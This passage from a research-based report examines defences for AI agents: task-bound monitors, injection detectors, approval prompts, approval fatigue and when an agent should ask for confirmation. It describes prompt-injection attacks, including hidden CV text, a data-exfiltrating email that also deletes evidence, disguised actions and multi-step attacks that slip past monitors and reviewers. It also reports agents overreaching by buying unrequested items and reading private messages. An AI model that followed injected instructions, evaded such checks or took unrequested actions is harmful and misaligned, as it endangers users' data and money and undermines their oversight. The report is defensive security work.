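| Task-bound capabilities | 1.3% | 71% | 7.7% | 99% |
| Task-bound capabilities, spotlighting and detector | 0% | 44% | 0% | 100% |

With the task-bound monitor in place, the smaller model proposed the attacker's action in 64% of attack runs and the larger one in 84%. The monitor let the action through in 2 runs (1.3%) for the smaller model and 12 (7.7%) for the larger. It therefore prevented most of the damage even though both models were hijacked in most attack runs.

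All 14 successful attacks came from one task, in which the agent was permitted to write a report on pressure readings and the attacker made it write a false one. If the runs were spread evenly over the tasks, every attack on that task succeeded against the larger model. A monitor can check that the agent is permitted to write the report, but not that the report is true. For the invoice assistant, a similar attack would be a forged bill in the name of a real supplier, or a false figure in a summary that the user relies on.

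The smaller model completed 71% of ordinary tasks behind the task-bound monitor and 50% with no defence. Without a monitor, it took unauthorised actions in 40% of the runs that contained no attack. Blocking those actions kept the model on task, so the monitor also limited overreach.

These models are far weaker than the ones in current products, so the rates at which they obeyed attackers are a poor guide to how a current agent would behave. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and nobody adapted them to the defences. The monitor's record was near-perfect partly because its capabilities matched exactly what the judging program counted as authorised, so it could hardly fail outside the report task, whereas a company that writes its own policy will make mistakes. The runs do provide good evidence that a monitor's protection need not depend on the model's resistance, since every successful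 attack used an action that the policy allowed.

The quality of the monitor's code also matters. Aljumaily and colleagues collected 33 ways of disguising a harmful action, such as adding a second recipient or using a web address that resembles a trusted one. The list of allowed tools would have let through 27 of them, the naive checks 18, the hardened checks 6 and the task-bound capabilities 1. With real models, the naive and hardened checks performed about equally well because the fixed attacks used no such disguises.

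### Results from simulation

Aljumaily and colleagues studied more persistent attackers and human approval only with a simulated model, not with real ones. In the harshest case, the simulated model always obeyed the attacker and tried every attack in the collection. They scored harm from 0 to 10, with 3 for writing a file, 5 for sending an email and 10 for sending out confidential data. Every defence that relied only on a model had an average harm of 10. With the task-bound monitor, attacks still succeeded in 23.1% of runs, but only through low-severity actions such as false reports, and the average harm was 0.69.

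Also asking a person to approve severe actions changed nothing, because the monitor had already blocked them all. Asking about milder actions in tainted sessions reduced the average harm from 0.69 to 0.26, but required 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task.

With human approval but no monitor, the same attacker, who could keep asking, got a severe action approved in every run. A reviewer who misses 10% of bad requests, independently each time, approves at least one of ten bad requests 65% of the time and at least one of 25 about 93% of the time. The simulated reviewer also became less careful with each request.

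A cap on approval requests prevents this kind of persistence. Once the agent reaches the cap, the program refuses every further action that would need approval. For the reviewer without a monitor, a cap of one request per run reduced average harm from 10 to 2.25 and severe actions from 100% of runs to 17.3%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 99.5% to 95.4%. Severe actions occurred in 37.4% of runs with a cap of two and 73.2% with a cap of four. For the combination of monitor, taint tracking and reviewer, a cap of one reduced harm from 0.24 to 0.04 and lowered task completion by half a percentage point. The exact figures depend on an invented reviewer, but a cap should help with any reviewer who sometimes misses harmful requests.

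Spotlighting with a detector stopped every attack on the real 7B model, and the estimated attack success rate after ten attempts was still zero. This result contradicted the simulation, which assumed that defences inside the model wear down as an attacker keeps trying, so that this combination eventually fails every time. In a separate test on the 1.5B model, a claim that the document's owner required the action worked half the time, while an urgent system notice worked 4% of the time. That ruled out the assumption that obedience rises steadily with the strength of the attack.

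The detector's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because no attacker tried to get around it. Willison describes an experiment in which 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences and adapted their methods to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. A detector is worth adding to a monitor, but it doesn't justify granting a dangerous permission.

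### The price in usefulness

Aljumaily and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. CaMeL therefore completed one-twelfth fewer tasks. If the invoice assistant lost the same share of 1,000 payments worth $5 each, the cost would be about $420 a year. Removing a worst loss of $20,000 saves $800 a year if *h* is 4%, but only $200 if it is 1%. A user with a robust model and few attackers could reasonably decline the protection.

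Newer figures suggest a smaller loss of ordinary work. The 7B model completed 99% of ordinary tasks both with and without the task-bound monitor, though with so few runs the true difference could be six percentage points either way. The researchers wrote both the tasks and the policy, so the two fitted together unusually well, and the monitor would probably reduce task completion more in a real office.

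Gu and Zhu represent the software release workflow described earlier as a *Petri net*, a diagram in which each action needs certain marks, such as an approval, and uses them up. A mark can carry a fingerprint of the file that a person approved, so an agent can't use it to release a different file. The same method could tie an approval to one payee and one amount.

The system was tested with a script in place of a model, in 10,000 runs at each injection rate from 0 to 50%, and never made an unauthorised release. With a filter that checked only for injected instructions, about 15% of runs ended in an unauthorised release even without injections, because the script sometimes proposed the release too early. The Petri net blocked those attempts, but it also refused about 1.5 harmless proposals per run for coming too soon. After a refusal, the script moved on to the next step and finished every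 task, but a real agent might give up.

A stricter policy can cause fewer interruptions. In one example, the agent tends to request a software release as soon as the tests are finished, before the security scan. These premature requests cause an average of 4.4 extra refusals if the policy permits the tests and scan in either order, but only 1.2 if the scan must come first. An agent that keeps asking to pay bills before matching them to orders might also cause fewer interruptions if it had to match them first.

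### Legitimate cases that no one foresaw

The main objection to fixed rules is that nobody can foresee every legitimate action. A supplier may change banks, or a court may order a payment to an account that no one has used before. Aljumaily and colleagues included unforeseen actions in 5% of their simulated ordinary runs, and the task-bound monitor still completed 98% of tasks. But they chose the 5% themselves, and a business with many new customers could face unforeseen actions much more often.

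People who write rules also forget to forbid some actions. In the simulation, average harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62 when each rule had a 20% chance of being absent, and to 3.21 at 40%. A policy that permits only listed actions is safer in this respect, since a forgotten entry blocks a legitimate action rather than permitting a harmful one. It also strengthens the objection, because more legitimate actions will be missing from the list.

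Letting the model make exceptions would give the decision back to the part of the system that the attacker can influence. As with the travel refunds, a model that accepts genuine changes of bank details will also accept some forged ones. Handling exceptions outside the agent is safer. The user could phone the supplier on a known number and then add the account on a screen that the agent can't operate. At ten minutes each and the earlier rate of 50 cents a minute, 20 exceptions a year would cost about $100.

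Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on the worst loss. If the assistant could send $20,000 to a stranger and *h* is 4%, the open permission costs an expected $800 a year, and the supplier list is clearly better. With a $2,000 limit, the expected cost falls to $80, slightly less than the cost of the phone calls. The user could then let the assistant pay new accounts, as long as the limit is firm and *h* is no higher than they think.

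The objection is strongest for open-ended work such as programming or research, where even the user doesn't know in advance which files, sites and commands the task will need. A list narrow enough to stop an attacker would probably block the work too, and people would switch it off. The user can still limit what the agent can reach. Willison recommends giving coding agents credentials only for test accounts with strict spending limits. The agent can then run commands that nobody foresaw, and a hijacker who steals the credentials can get into only the test account.

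## How many bad actions do people catch when asked to approve?

Asking a person to approve actions is worthwhile only if they catch enough of the bad ones. Researchers measure this catch rate by showing people requests they ought to refuse and counting how many they refuse.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published the largest such experiment in August 2026, when it announced that an automated reviewer would replace most approval prompts in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They approved or refused the agent's requests in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, but approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behavior it measured.

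Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The sampling error on the testers' refusal rate is about two percentage points either way. Testers also refused less often as sessions went on, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

In the invoice example, where 1 payment in 10,000 is bad and each bad payment loses $20,000, a reviewer who catches 17% of bad payments prevents an average loss of 34 cents per payment reviewed, and one who catches 5% prevents 10 cents. A one-minute review costs 50 cents, so neither reviewer is worth asking.

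People might do better on their own computers. A tester who approves a deletion in a test environment loses nothing, and someone new to the code may not know which files matter. Paid testers may also want to finish quickly, but so do many employees. But people tend to be more careful in an evaluation, and nobody had disguised these commands. So people may catch more than 13.6% of an agent's careless mistakes in their own files, but they probably catch less than 13.6% of disguised attacks.

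The testers' expertise is unclear. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, but a chart caption that Willison quotes calls them "paid developers". Anthropic was also promoting the automated alternative, so it benefited from reporting a low catch rate for humans. The article doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of prompts in ordinary use. If the testers refused at that rate regardless of the command, about 32 of them would have refused the dangerous one by chance.

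The fall from 17% to 5% may reflect differences between testers, since each saw only one dangerous command. Those who had answered 50 prompts before seeing it may have been faster and less careful from the start. The experimenters could have ruled this out only by placing the dangerous prompt at a random position, and the article doesn't say whether they did. It does report that the automated reviewer's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise.

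### Noticing that an agent is compromised

A prompt to approve a command at least shows the user the dangerous action. A hijacked agent can also mislead its user through its ordinary work, such as by recommending the wrong job candidate. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice this. Its 303 participants each completed three of nine tasks with agents the researchers had compromised. In one task, hidden text in a CV inflated the candidate's qualifications. In another, an email made the agent send personal information to the attacker and delete the evidence.

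Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning: a notice at the start, a small reminder beside every reply, or a dialog that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. The rates were 8.6% with the notice, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the dialog. Fewer people could correctly describe the attack, 2.7% with the notice and 17.2% with the dialog.

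Nobody had to approve or refuse a specific action, so these figures are not catch rates. But a user who noticed nothing would have had little reason to refuse, so the catch rate for attacks like these is unlikely to be much higher. Every task contained an attack, so we also don't know how many people would have found something unusual when there was no attack. The comparison between warnings is less certain than the low overall rate, because the paper gives the group sizes as about 100 each in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another.

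The dialog helped most when people could easily check the output. When a compromised agent wrote "Universität" instead of "University" in a cover letter, the share of people who noticed something rose from 6.3% with the notice to 40% with the dialog. Another agent added $10 to a competitor's fare in a travel comparison, which users could discover only by checking the price elsewhere, and the share rose from 7.9% to 15%.

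Knowing that a task was risky didn't help much either. Participants rated a false score on a depression questionnaire as the most severe of the attacks, at 4.33 out of 5, but only 7.3% noticed anything wrong.

### What the approval screen shows

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied whether a better screen would help. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an external auditor. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can recognise the problem only by knowing what the user prohibited and how the agent made the file.

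The researchers randomly varied neither the facts nor the decision between their two most detailed screens, which allowed them to separate the effect of information from that of its arrangement. They assigned 80 volunteers to four screens, 20 to each:

- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The detailed prompt added the exact contents of the tool call.
- The log added the user's original restriction and every earlier step in order of time.
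- The consequence screen contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. In the example, it said that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It left the reviewer to judge whether that was allowed.

Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six of them about malicious requests.

| Screen | Catch rate | False block rate | Median time per decision |
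|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Detailed prompt | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence screen | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging the same facts raised the catch rate by a further 8.3 percentage points, but this gain is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated it at 7.9 points, with a 95% interval of −3.8 to 19.7.

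The better screens also led people to refuse more legitimate requests, which matters when attacks are rare. Suppose reviewers of the invoice payments had these error rates and their time cost 50 cents a minute. If the loss were $20,000, asking would be worth $3.35 per payment with the conventional prompt and $3.53 with the consequence screen, only 18 cents more. If the loss were $100,000, asking with the conventional prompt would lose $1.05 per payment, which is worse than blocking, while asking with the consequence screen would be worth $1.60.

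In real use, reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of malicious requests. Half of the requests in the study were malicious, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. They were unpaid, came from social media communities and dealt with a fixed set of scenarios. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

The consequence statements in the study were also correct, but a real product would need software to work them out. In a separate test, the study's monitoring program identified 107 of 120 violations. A reviewer might see a reassuring screen for the other 13. The program could also block actions without a person, which reduced the number of runs in which one agent carried out an unauthorised action from 52 to 6 out of 120. The number of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell from 104 to 100.

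### Why people approve bad actions

*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. Approval fatigue is habituation to permission prompts. As prompts accumulate, people pay less attention and catch a smaller share of bad actions. The problem existed long before agents. A 2013 study of browser warnings found that Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of warnings about a site's security certificate, according to the blog tianpan.co (2026). Hossain and colleagues cite other research in which few phone users paid attention to or understood the permissions an app requested at installation, and people accepted consent dialogs that resembled familiar ones.

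Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the same effect in real work. They studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

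But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify approving more of it. Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. They consider habituation the better explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. This is some evidence of habituation, but better code would also need fewer comments. Anthropic's experiment avoids this problem because every command counted in its results was dangerous. Together the two results make habituation likely, though neither shows how quickly it sets in for one person.

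Many prompts also don't state what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 public reports of agents damaging files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to a mode that approved everything, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. The study gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command that runs whatever code the file contains. Even a user who reads that prompt carefully can't tell whether the command is safe. People mostly report accidents, so these reports are a poor guide to how common the problem is, but they show that attention alone would not prevent every accident.

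Developers seem to examine code more carefully than commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be chance. Developers who inspected *diffs*, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without a close look. This may be because a diff gives developers something concrete to check, or because developers who are already careful are more likely to inspect diffs.

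Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how much and how long people had used agents. These figures are self-reported and don't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless, but they are a reason to doubt that awareness training would fix the problem.

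Trust in the agent also reduces scrutiny. In Li and colleagues' study, people with little trust in the agent's output during a task noticed something wrong 23.2% of the time, compared with 7.0% for the rest. Part of this gap may arise because noticing something odd lowers trust. Warnings can even increase trust. Some participants who had missed an attack took the alerts as a sign that the system was protecting them, and one said the alerts "improved my overall sense of safety".

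People also have little idea when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks, which the programmers knew covered only basic functions. They failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's assurance that they checked carefully is therefore weak evidence that an action is safe. According to Hossain and colleagues, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that a display that helped people find an agent's errors faster also gave them more false confidence.

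Finally, an attacker can divide a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. The scalex.dev article *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* includes an example from programming. Developers run the command `npm run build` many times a day, but it executes whatever instructions the file `package.json` contains. If the agent has already edited that file, the approval covers commands the user never saw. The auditor's report in Hossain and colleagues' example works the same way.

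When a violation depends on a connection across several steps, reading each prompt more carefully doesn't help, because the evidence is in an earlier step. Showing the steps together may not be enough either. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such malicious requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the consequence screen. The sample is too small to rule out a benefit, but Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short to explain a long chain of steps. For these attacks, code that tracks where data came from seems a better first defence than a reviewer.

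### The case for human review

Defenders of human review can reply that these experiments are mostly evidence against bad approval prompts, and that people would pay attention if an agent asked rarely and explained the consequences. An attentive expert also knows things that no automated reviewer sees. The owner of a small firm may remember that the firm is in dispute with a supplier, or that the colleague who supposedly approved an invoice left in the spring.

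The best-supported claim is that catch rates vary with the circumstances. In Yan's trial of standing rules, people without software backgrounds who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. scalex.dev reports that players who approved or refused an agent's commands in a browser game missed about one threat in three over 40,000 plays.

| Reviewers | Bad requests among those shown | Catch rate |
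|---|---|---|
| Paid testers in a coding study | One per session | 13.6% |
| Volunteers with a conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Lay users approving a simulated day | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Players of a game about spotting threats | Not reported | About 67% |
| Volunteers with the consequence screen | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The catch rate was lowest in the setting where bad requests were rarest and nobody had told the reviewers to look for them. This fits the view that rarity matters, but the studies also differ in the people, the prompts and the actions, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to rarity. The rarity explanation also gives only limited support to human review, because attacks stay rare even if a designer reduces the number of prompts. If the invoice assistant makes 1,000 payments a year and 1 in 10,000 is bad, its reviewer will see a bad one about once in ten years.

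A company could show reviewers bad requests more often by planting harmless test requests and telling them which ones they missed. Dissanayake and colleagues' results give this some support. Their programmers fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier work performed, though practice may explain part of the gain. The effect of seeing a single failure seemed to fade quickly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task in which the agent visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task without a defect came in between.

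There is less evidence that people pay attention when prompts are rare and important. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people completed web tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing others. The sites contained manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share personal data. Participants almost always examined the agent's action when it asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order. The manipulation was avoided more often in supervised tasks than in unsupervised ones for 10 of the 16 designs, equally often for four and less often for two. But participants reported noticing fewer manipulative designs when supervising, because they concentrated on what the agent had chosen. The sample was small, and the better results may be due as much to the agent as to its supervisors.

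People also supervise agents in ways other than answering approval prompts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers controlling agents when they configure them, plan the work and verify the results. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, but the difference suggests that people do engage when the decision is about what they want.

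The evidence on expertise is mixed. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%, although only six people were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no apparent difference. Li and colleagues found the opposite pattern, which they call the "Expert's Paradox". With the notice at the start, 6.8% of participants with advanced technical expertise noticed an attack, compared with 9.6% of the others. That gap is small enough to be chance, but it doesn't show that technical knowledge protects people. Fixing code depends more directly on programming skill than noticing an attack does.

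None of these experiments properly tests the claim about private knowledge, because the participants worked on unfamiliar code, invented companies or simulated errands. Anthropic's testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated reviewer let through, but they weren't working on their own projects, where they might have recognised that something was wrong. The owner who knows about the disputed bill could do much better if the prompt names the supplier and the owner reads the prompt. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

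## How often should an agent ask?

The calculations so far have counted only the reviewer's time against each review. Among other drawbacks, an approval prompt also makes the user less attentive to the other prompts, so the number of prompts affects how well each one works.

### What a confirmation costs

Reading time is the easiest burden to measure. In Yan's trial, people who had set standing rules answered 381 prompts in 3,414.6 seconds, or about nine seconds each. If their time is worth 50 cents a minute, each prompt costs 7.5 cents. Harder decisions take longer. Volunteers who judged an agent's requests from a full log of its steps took a median of 39 seconds.

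The user also has to leave other work and find their place again. If that takes a minute, each interruption costs 50 cents, however short the prompt is. Meanwhile, the agent waits for an answer. A programmer who comes back from lunch to find that the agent stopped at its first question has lost an hour of its work.

Combining prompts saves most of the interruption cost. If each prompt takes a minute of interruption and nine seconds of reading, twenty separate payment prompts would cost $11.50. One list of the same twenty payments would cost $2, with 50 cents for the interruption and $1.50 for the reading. However, the saving is real only if people check the last payment as carefully as the first, which they may not do.

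The wording of a question matters too. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) score the effort an agent's questions require. Each question counts as one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if the agent could have avoided it, for example because the user had already answered it or the agent could look up the answer. When two conversations contained the same number of questions, human judges who saw a difference in effort agreed with this measure 75% of the time.

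Each approval prompt leaves users with less attention for later ones, an effect called approval fatigue. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review under time pressure.

### Pricing the attention

Suppose a designer ranks the agent's proposed actions by *qL*, the expected loss from allowing each one, and shows the user only the top *n*. The program allows the rest, and every action is useful enough that blocking it would be worse than allowing it. Let *x*ₙ be the *qL* of the *n*th action and *S*ₙ the total for the top *n*. Let *d*(*n*) be the catch rate when the user regularly sees *n* prompts, and let *c* cover all the other costs of a prompt, including legitimate actions that the user wrongly stops. Showing *n* prompts is then worth

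*d*(*n*)*S*ₙ − *nc*.

Subtracting the value of showing *n* − 1 prompts gives the condition for adding the *n*th:

*d*(*n*)*x*ₙ > *c* + [*d*(*n* − 1) − *d*(*n*)]*S*ₙ₋₁.

The left side is the loss that the new prompt prevents. The last term on the right is the loss added by spreading the user's attention over more prompts. It equals the fall in the catch rate multiplied by the summed *qL* of the prompts the user was already seeing.

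The table uses invented numbers, with *c* at 50 cents and a catch rate that falls by five percentage points with each prompt. The fifth action is the ordinary invoice payment, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $20,000.

| Prompts shown | *qL* of the last one | Catch rate | Loss prevented | Loss prevented minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | 60% | $12.00 | $11.50 |
| 2 | $10 | 55% | $16.50 | $15.50 |
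| 3 | $5 | 50% | $17.50 | $16.00 |
| 4 | $3 | 45% | $17.10 | $15.10 |
| 5 | $2 | 40% | $16.00 | $13.50 |

Three prompts are best. A fourth would prevent an average loss of $1.35 but cost $2.25. Of that, 50 cents is for the prompt itself, and $1.75 is because it lowers the catch rate on the first three, which have a combined *qL* of $35. A designer who ignored the effect on attention would show the fourth prompt and the fifth as well.

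Real catch rates probably fall more slowly. If the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment was due to fatigue and was spread evenly over 50 prompts, each prompt lowered the catch rate by about 0.24 percentage points. With a total *qL* of $40, that adds nearly 10 cents of expected loss per prompt, slightly more than the cost of reading the prompt.

The formula can mislead once the catch rate stops falling. When a user already approves almost everything, one more prompt does little further harm, so it may pass the test even though the user would be better off with far fewer prompts. A designer should therefore compare the totals for every *n*, as in the last column, rather than add prompts for as long as the next one passes.

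Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this trade-off with 125 mostly difficult actions by a coding agent. The simulated reviewer was perfect for the first 50 reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. When the reviewer checked every action, 39% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22% when it checked only the riskiest 72%. For reviewers who tired after 10 or 25 reviews, the best share of actions to review was 64%. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and any curve that falls steeply enough will produce a result like this. The simulation therefore shows that asking about everything can be worse than asking about less, but not what share is best for real people.

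Among the code reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study whose approval rates changed by at least five percentage points, 65% approved more of the agents' code over time and 35% approved less. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone inspect long runs of approvals by one person, but a private user has nobody to rotate with. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that some users switched to approving everything to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, which reduces the catch rate to zero for every action.

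A fixed cap on questions is a cruder way to save attention, but it can work better than telling the model to ask sparingly. In customer-service tasks with simulated users, Zhang and colleagues found that caps of one to three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 36% to 73%, and by more than half on average. The eight models kept 86% to 94% of the score they earned without a cap. An instruction to ask sparingly reduced the demand by about 16%, though it also lowered performance less.

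The cap covered questions about what the customer wanted, but not confirmations required by the company's policy. When an agent reached the cap, it carried on without asking. For a risky action, the program should instead refuse, as with the caps on approval requests considered earlier. Otherwise an attacker could use up the questions and then act freely.

### Placing checks in a long task

The ranking, like Horvitz's rule, treats each action separately. To plan checks for a whole task, Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people supervise agents on jobs such as booking a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Most *confirmed* whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they *diagnosed* the problem by going through the steps from the beginning, *corrected* the first wrong step, and waited while the agent *redid* the rest.

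Checking only at the end saves confirmations but makes diagnosis and redoing slower. Checking every step does the reverse. Zhou and colleagues find the fastest schedule by *dynamic programming*, which solves a problem backwards from its last step. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. Let *V*(*i*) be the shortest expected time from step *i* to a correct finish. The expected time with a check at *j* is

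*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirm + P(no error)*V*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*)[diagnose + correct + redo + *V*(*m* − 1)],

where the sum covers each step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. Diagnosis takes longer the further the first error is from the last verified step, and redoing takes longer the more steps the agent has taken since the error. The program calculates *V* for the last step, then the one before it, and so on, each time choosing the *j* with the lowest expected time.

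The example has five steps with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Each confirmation, each inspected step and each redone step takes one second. Correction time doesn't affect the comparison, because the user has to correct every error no matter when they find it. Suppose the user has just verified step 3. Checking after both step 4 and step 5 takes an expected 3.06 seconds. Checking only after step 5 takes an expected 2.39 seconds, which is less because steps 4 and 5 are usually both right. The published schedule therefore skips the check after step 4, but has the user check after steps 2 and 3, when the agent has just finished its least reliable steps.

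The exact schedule may be wrong. Calculated by hand, the printed formula would also skip the check after step 3, because going straight from step 2 to the end takes about 3.2 seconds, compared with 3.7 when stopping at step 3. With either schedule, most of the value comes from checking early, when errors are likely and much of the task still depends on the result.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the approach with 48 people and simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task once with intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks reduced the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. Participants also spent 38% less time on each confirmation, because they only had to think about the latest steps.

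Checks cut the time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late. The main comparison used only pairs of runs with an error in the same place, so it leaves out runs without errors, where extra checks only add time. At the success rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would contain no error, and the share would be much higher for a more reliable agent.

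Most participants (77%) disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow. But supervising the agent was their only task, so this is weak evidence of how checks would affect someone writing a report while an agent pays their bills.

### When the agent can't redo the step

Zhou and colleagues' formula measures everything in time and assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step. If step 4 sends $20,000 to a thief, a check after step 5 comes too late, so the program has to ask before the payment. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

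The ordinary invoice payment has an expected loss of $2, which is worth four minutes of the user's time at 50 cents a minute. The average task in the study took less than four minutes with intermediate checks. A reviewer who caught 90% of bad payments would save the equivalent of 3.6 minutes per check, so a one-minute check is well worth making if it happens before the payment.

An attack also breaks other assumptions of the model. The model gives each step its own chance of error, but an attacker can choose which step to attack, and would prefer one just after a check. The model also assumes that a user who looks at a wrong result will recognise the error, but even without an attacker, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of the 40 trials in the first study. Finally, the model treats every earlier step as correct once the user has verified the current one. The attack on the auditor's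 report would break this assumption, because copying the data looks harmless until the agent sends the file.

So checks against attacks should depend on what the agent is about to do, not on how many steps it has taken. The invoice assistant could read the mail, match bills to orders and draft twenty payments without asking, because the user can discard a bad draft. It would then show the user all the drafts before sending any money. A check after the first few drafts might still save time if the assistant had misunderstood the task, but it would be optional.

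Prompts could also help users decide which actions to check carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts show how fully the user could recover from an action. A user could then safely hurry through a prompt about a draft and slow down for one about a transfer.

### Rules written in advance

An agent can also ask less often if the user makes some decisions beforehand. In Yan's comparison of three designs, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were part of the assigned tasks, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

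The first group approved or refused each action. For the second group, an automated reviewer had allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of the four categories described earlier, such as spending money or accessing private information.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
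|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Standing rules reduced the number of prompts by about 40%, but the 13 seconds they saved could easily be due to chance. They also blocked less overreach than requiring approval for every action. The adjusted difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1), or about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person. The difference between standing rules and automated review was smaller and was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

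The rules did little because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Users were then lenient when prompted. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead under standing rules, users had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

It is less clear why people with standing rules approved so much. They approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group asked about every action. Part of this gap could come from selection, because people who chose "never" for a category of actions were probably the strictest, and they saw no prompts in that category. But the share of overreach blocked, which includes actions stopped by "never" rules, was still much lower in the group with standing rules. Perhaps people felt that setting rules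 had already protected them, or took a prompt as a sign that their rules allowed the action. The trial didn't test either explanation.

Participants could have done much better with the same four categories. Every private-data action that day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of it without stopping anything useful. Only 10 of the 35 chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable, since they didn't know what the agent would try and might have wanted it to read a bank statement one day. A category as broad as "spend money" covers both the airport ride the user asked for and the lounge pass they didn't ask for, so the user has to block both or permit both.

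Some of the overreach may also have been welcome. In the group that approved every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan counted this as a failure because the task didn't include the call, but many users would be pleased. The study also involved no real money or messages. Yan added people to the standing-rules group after the first round of recruitment, so not everyone was assigned at random, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, among those who were.

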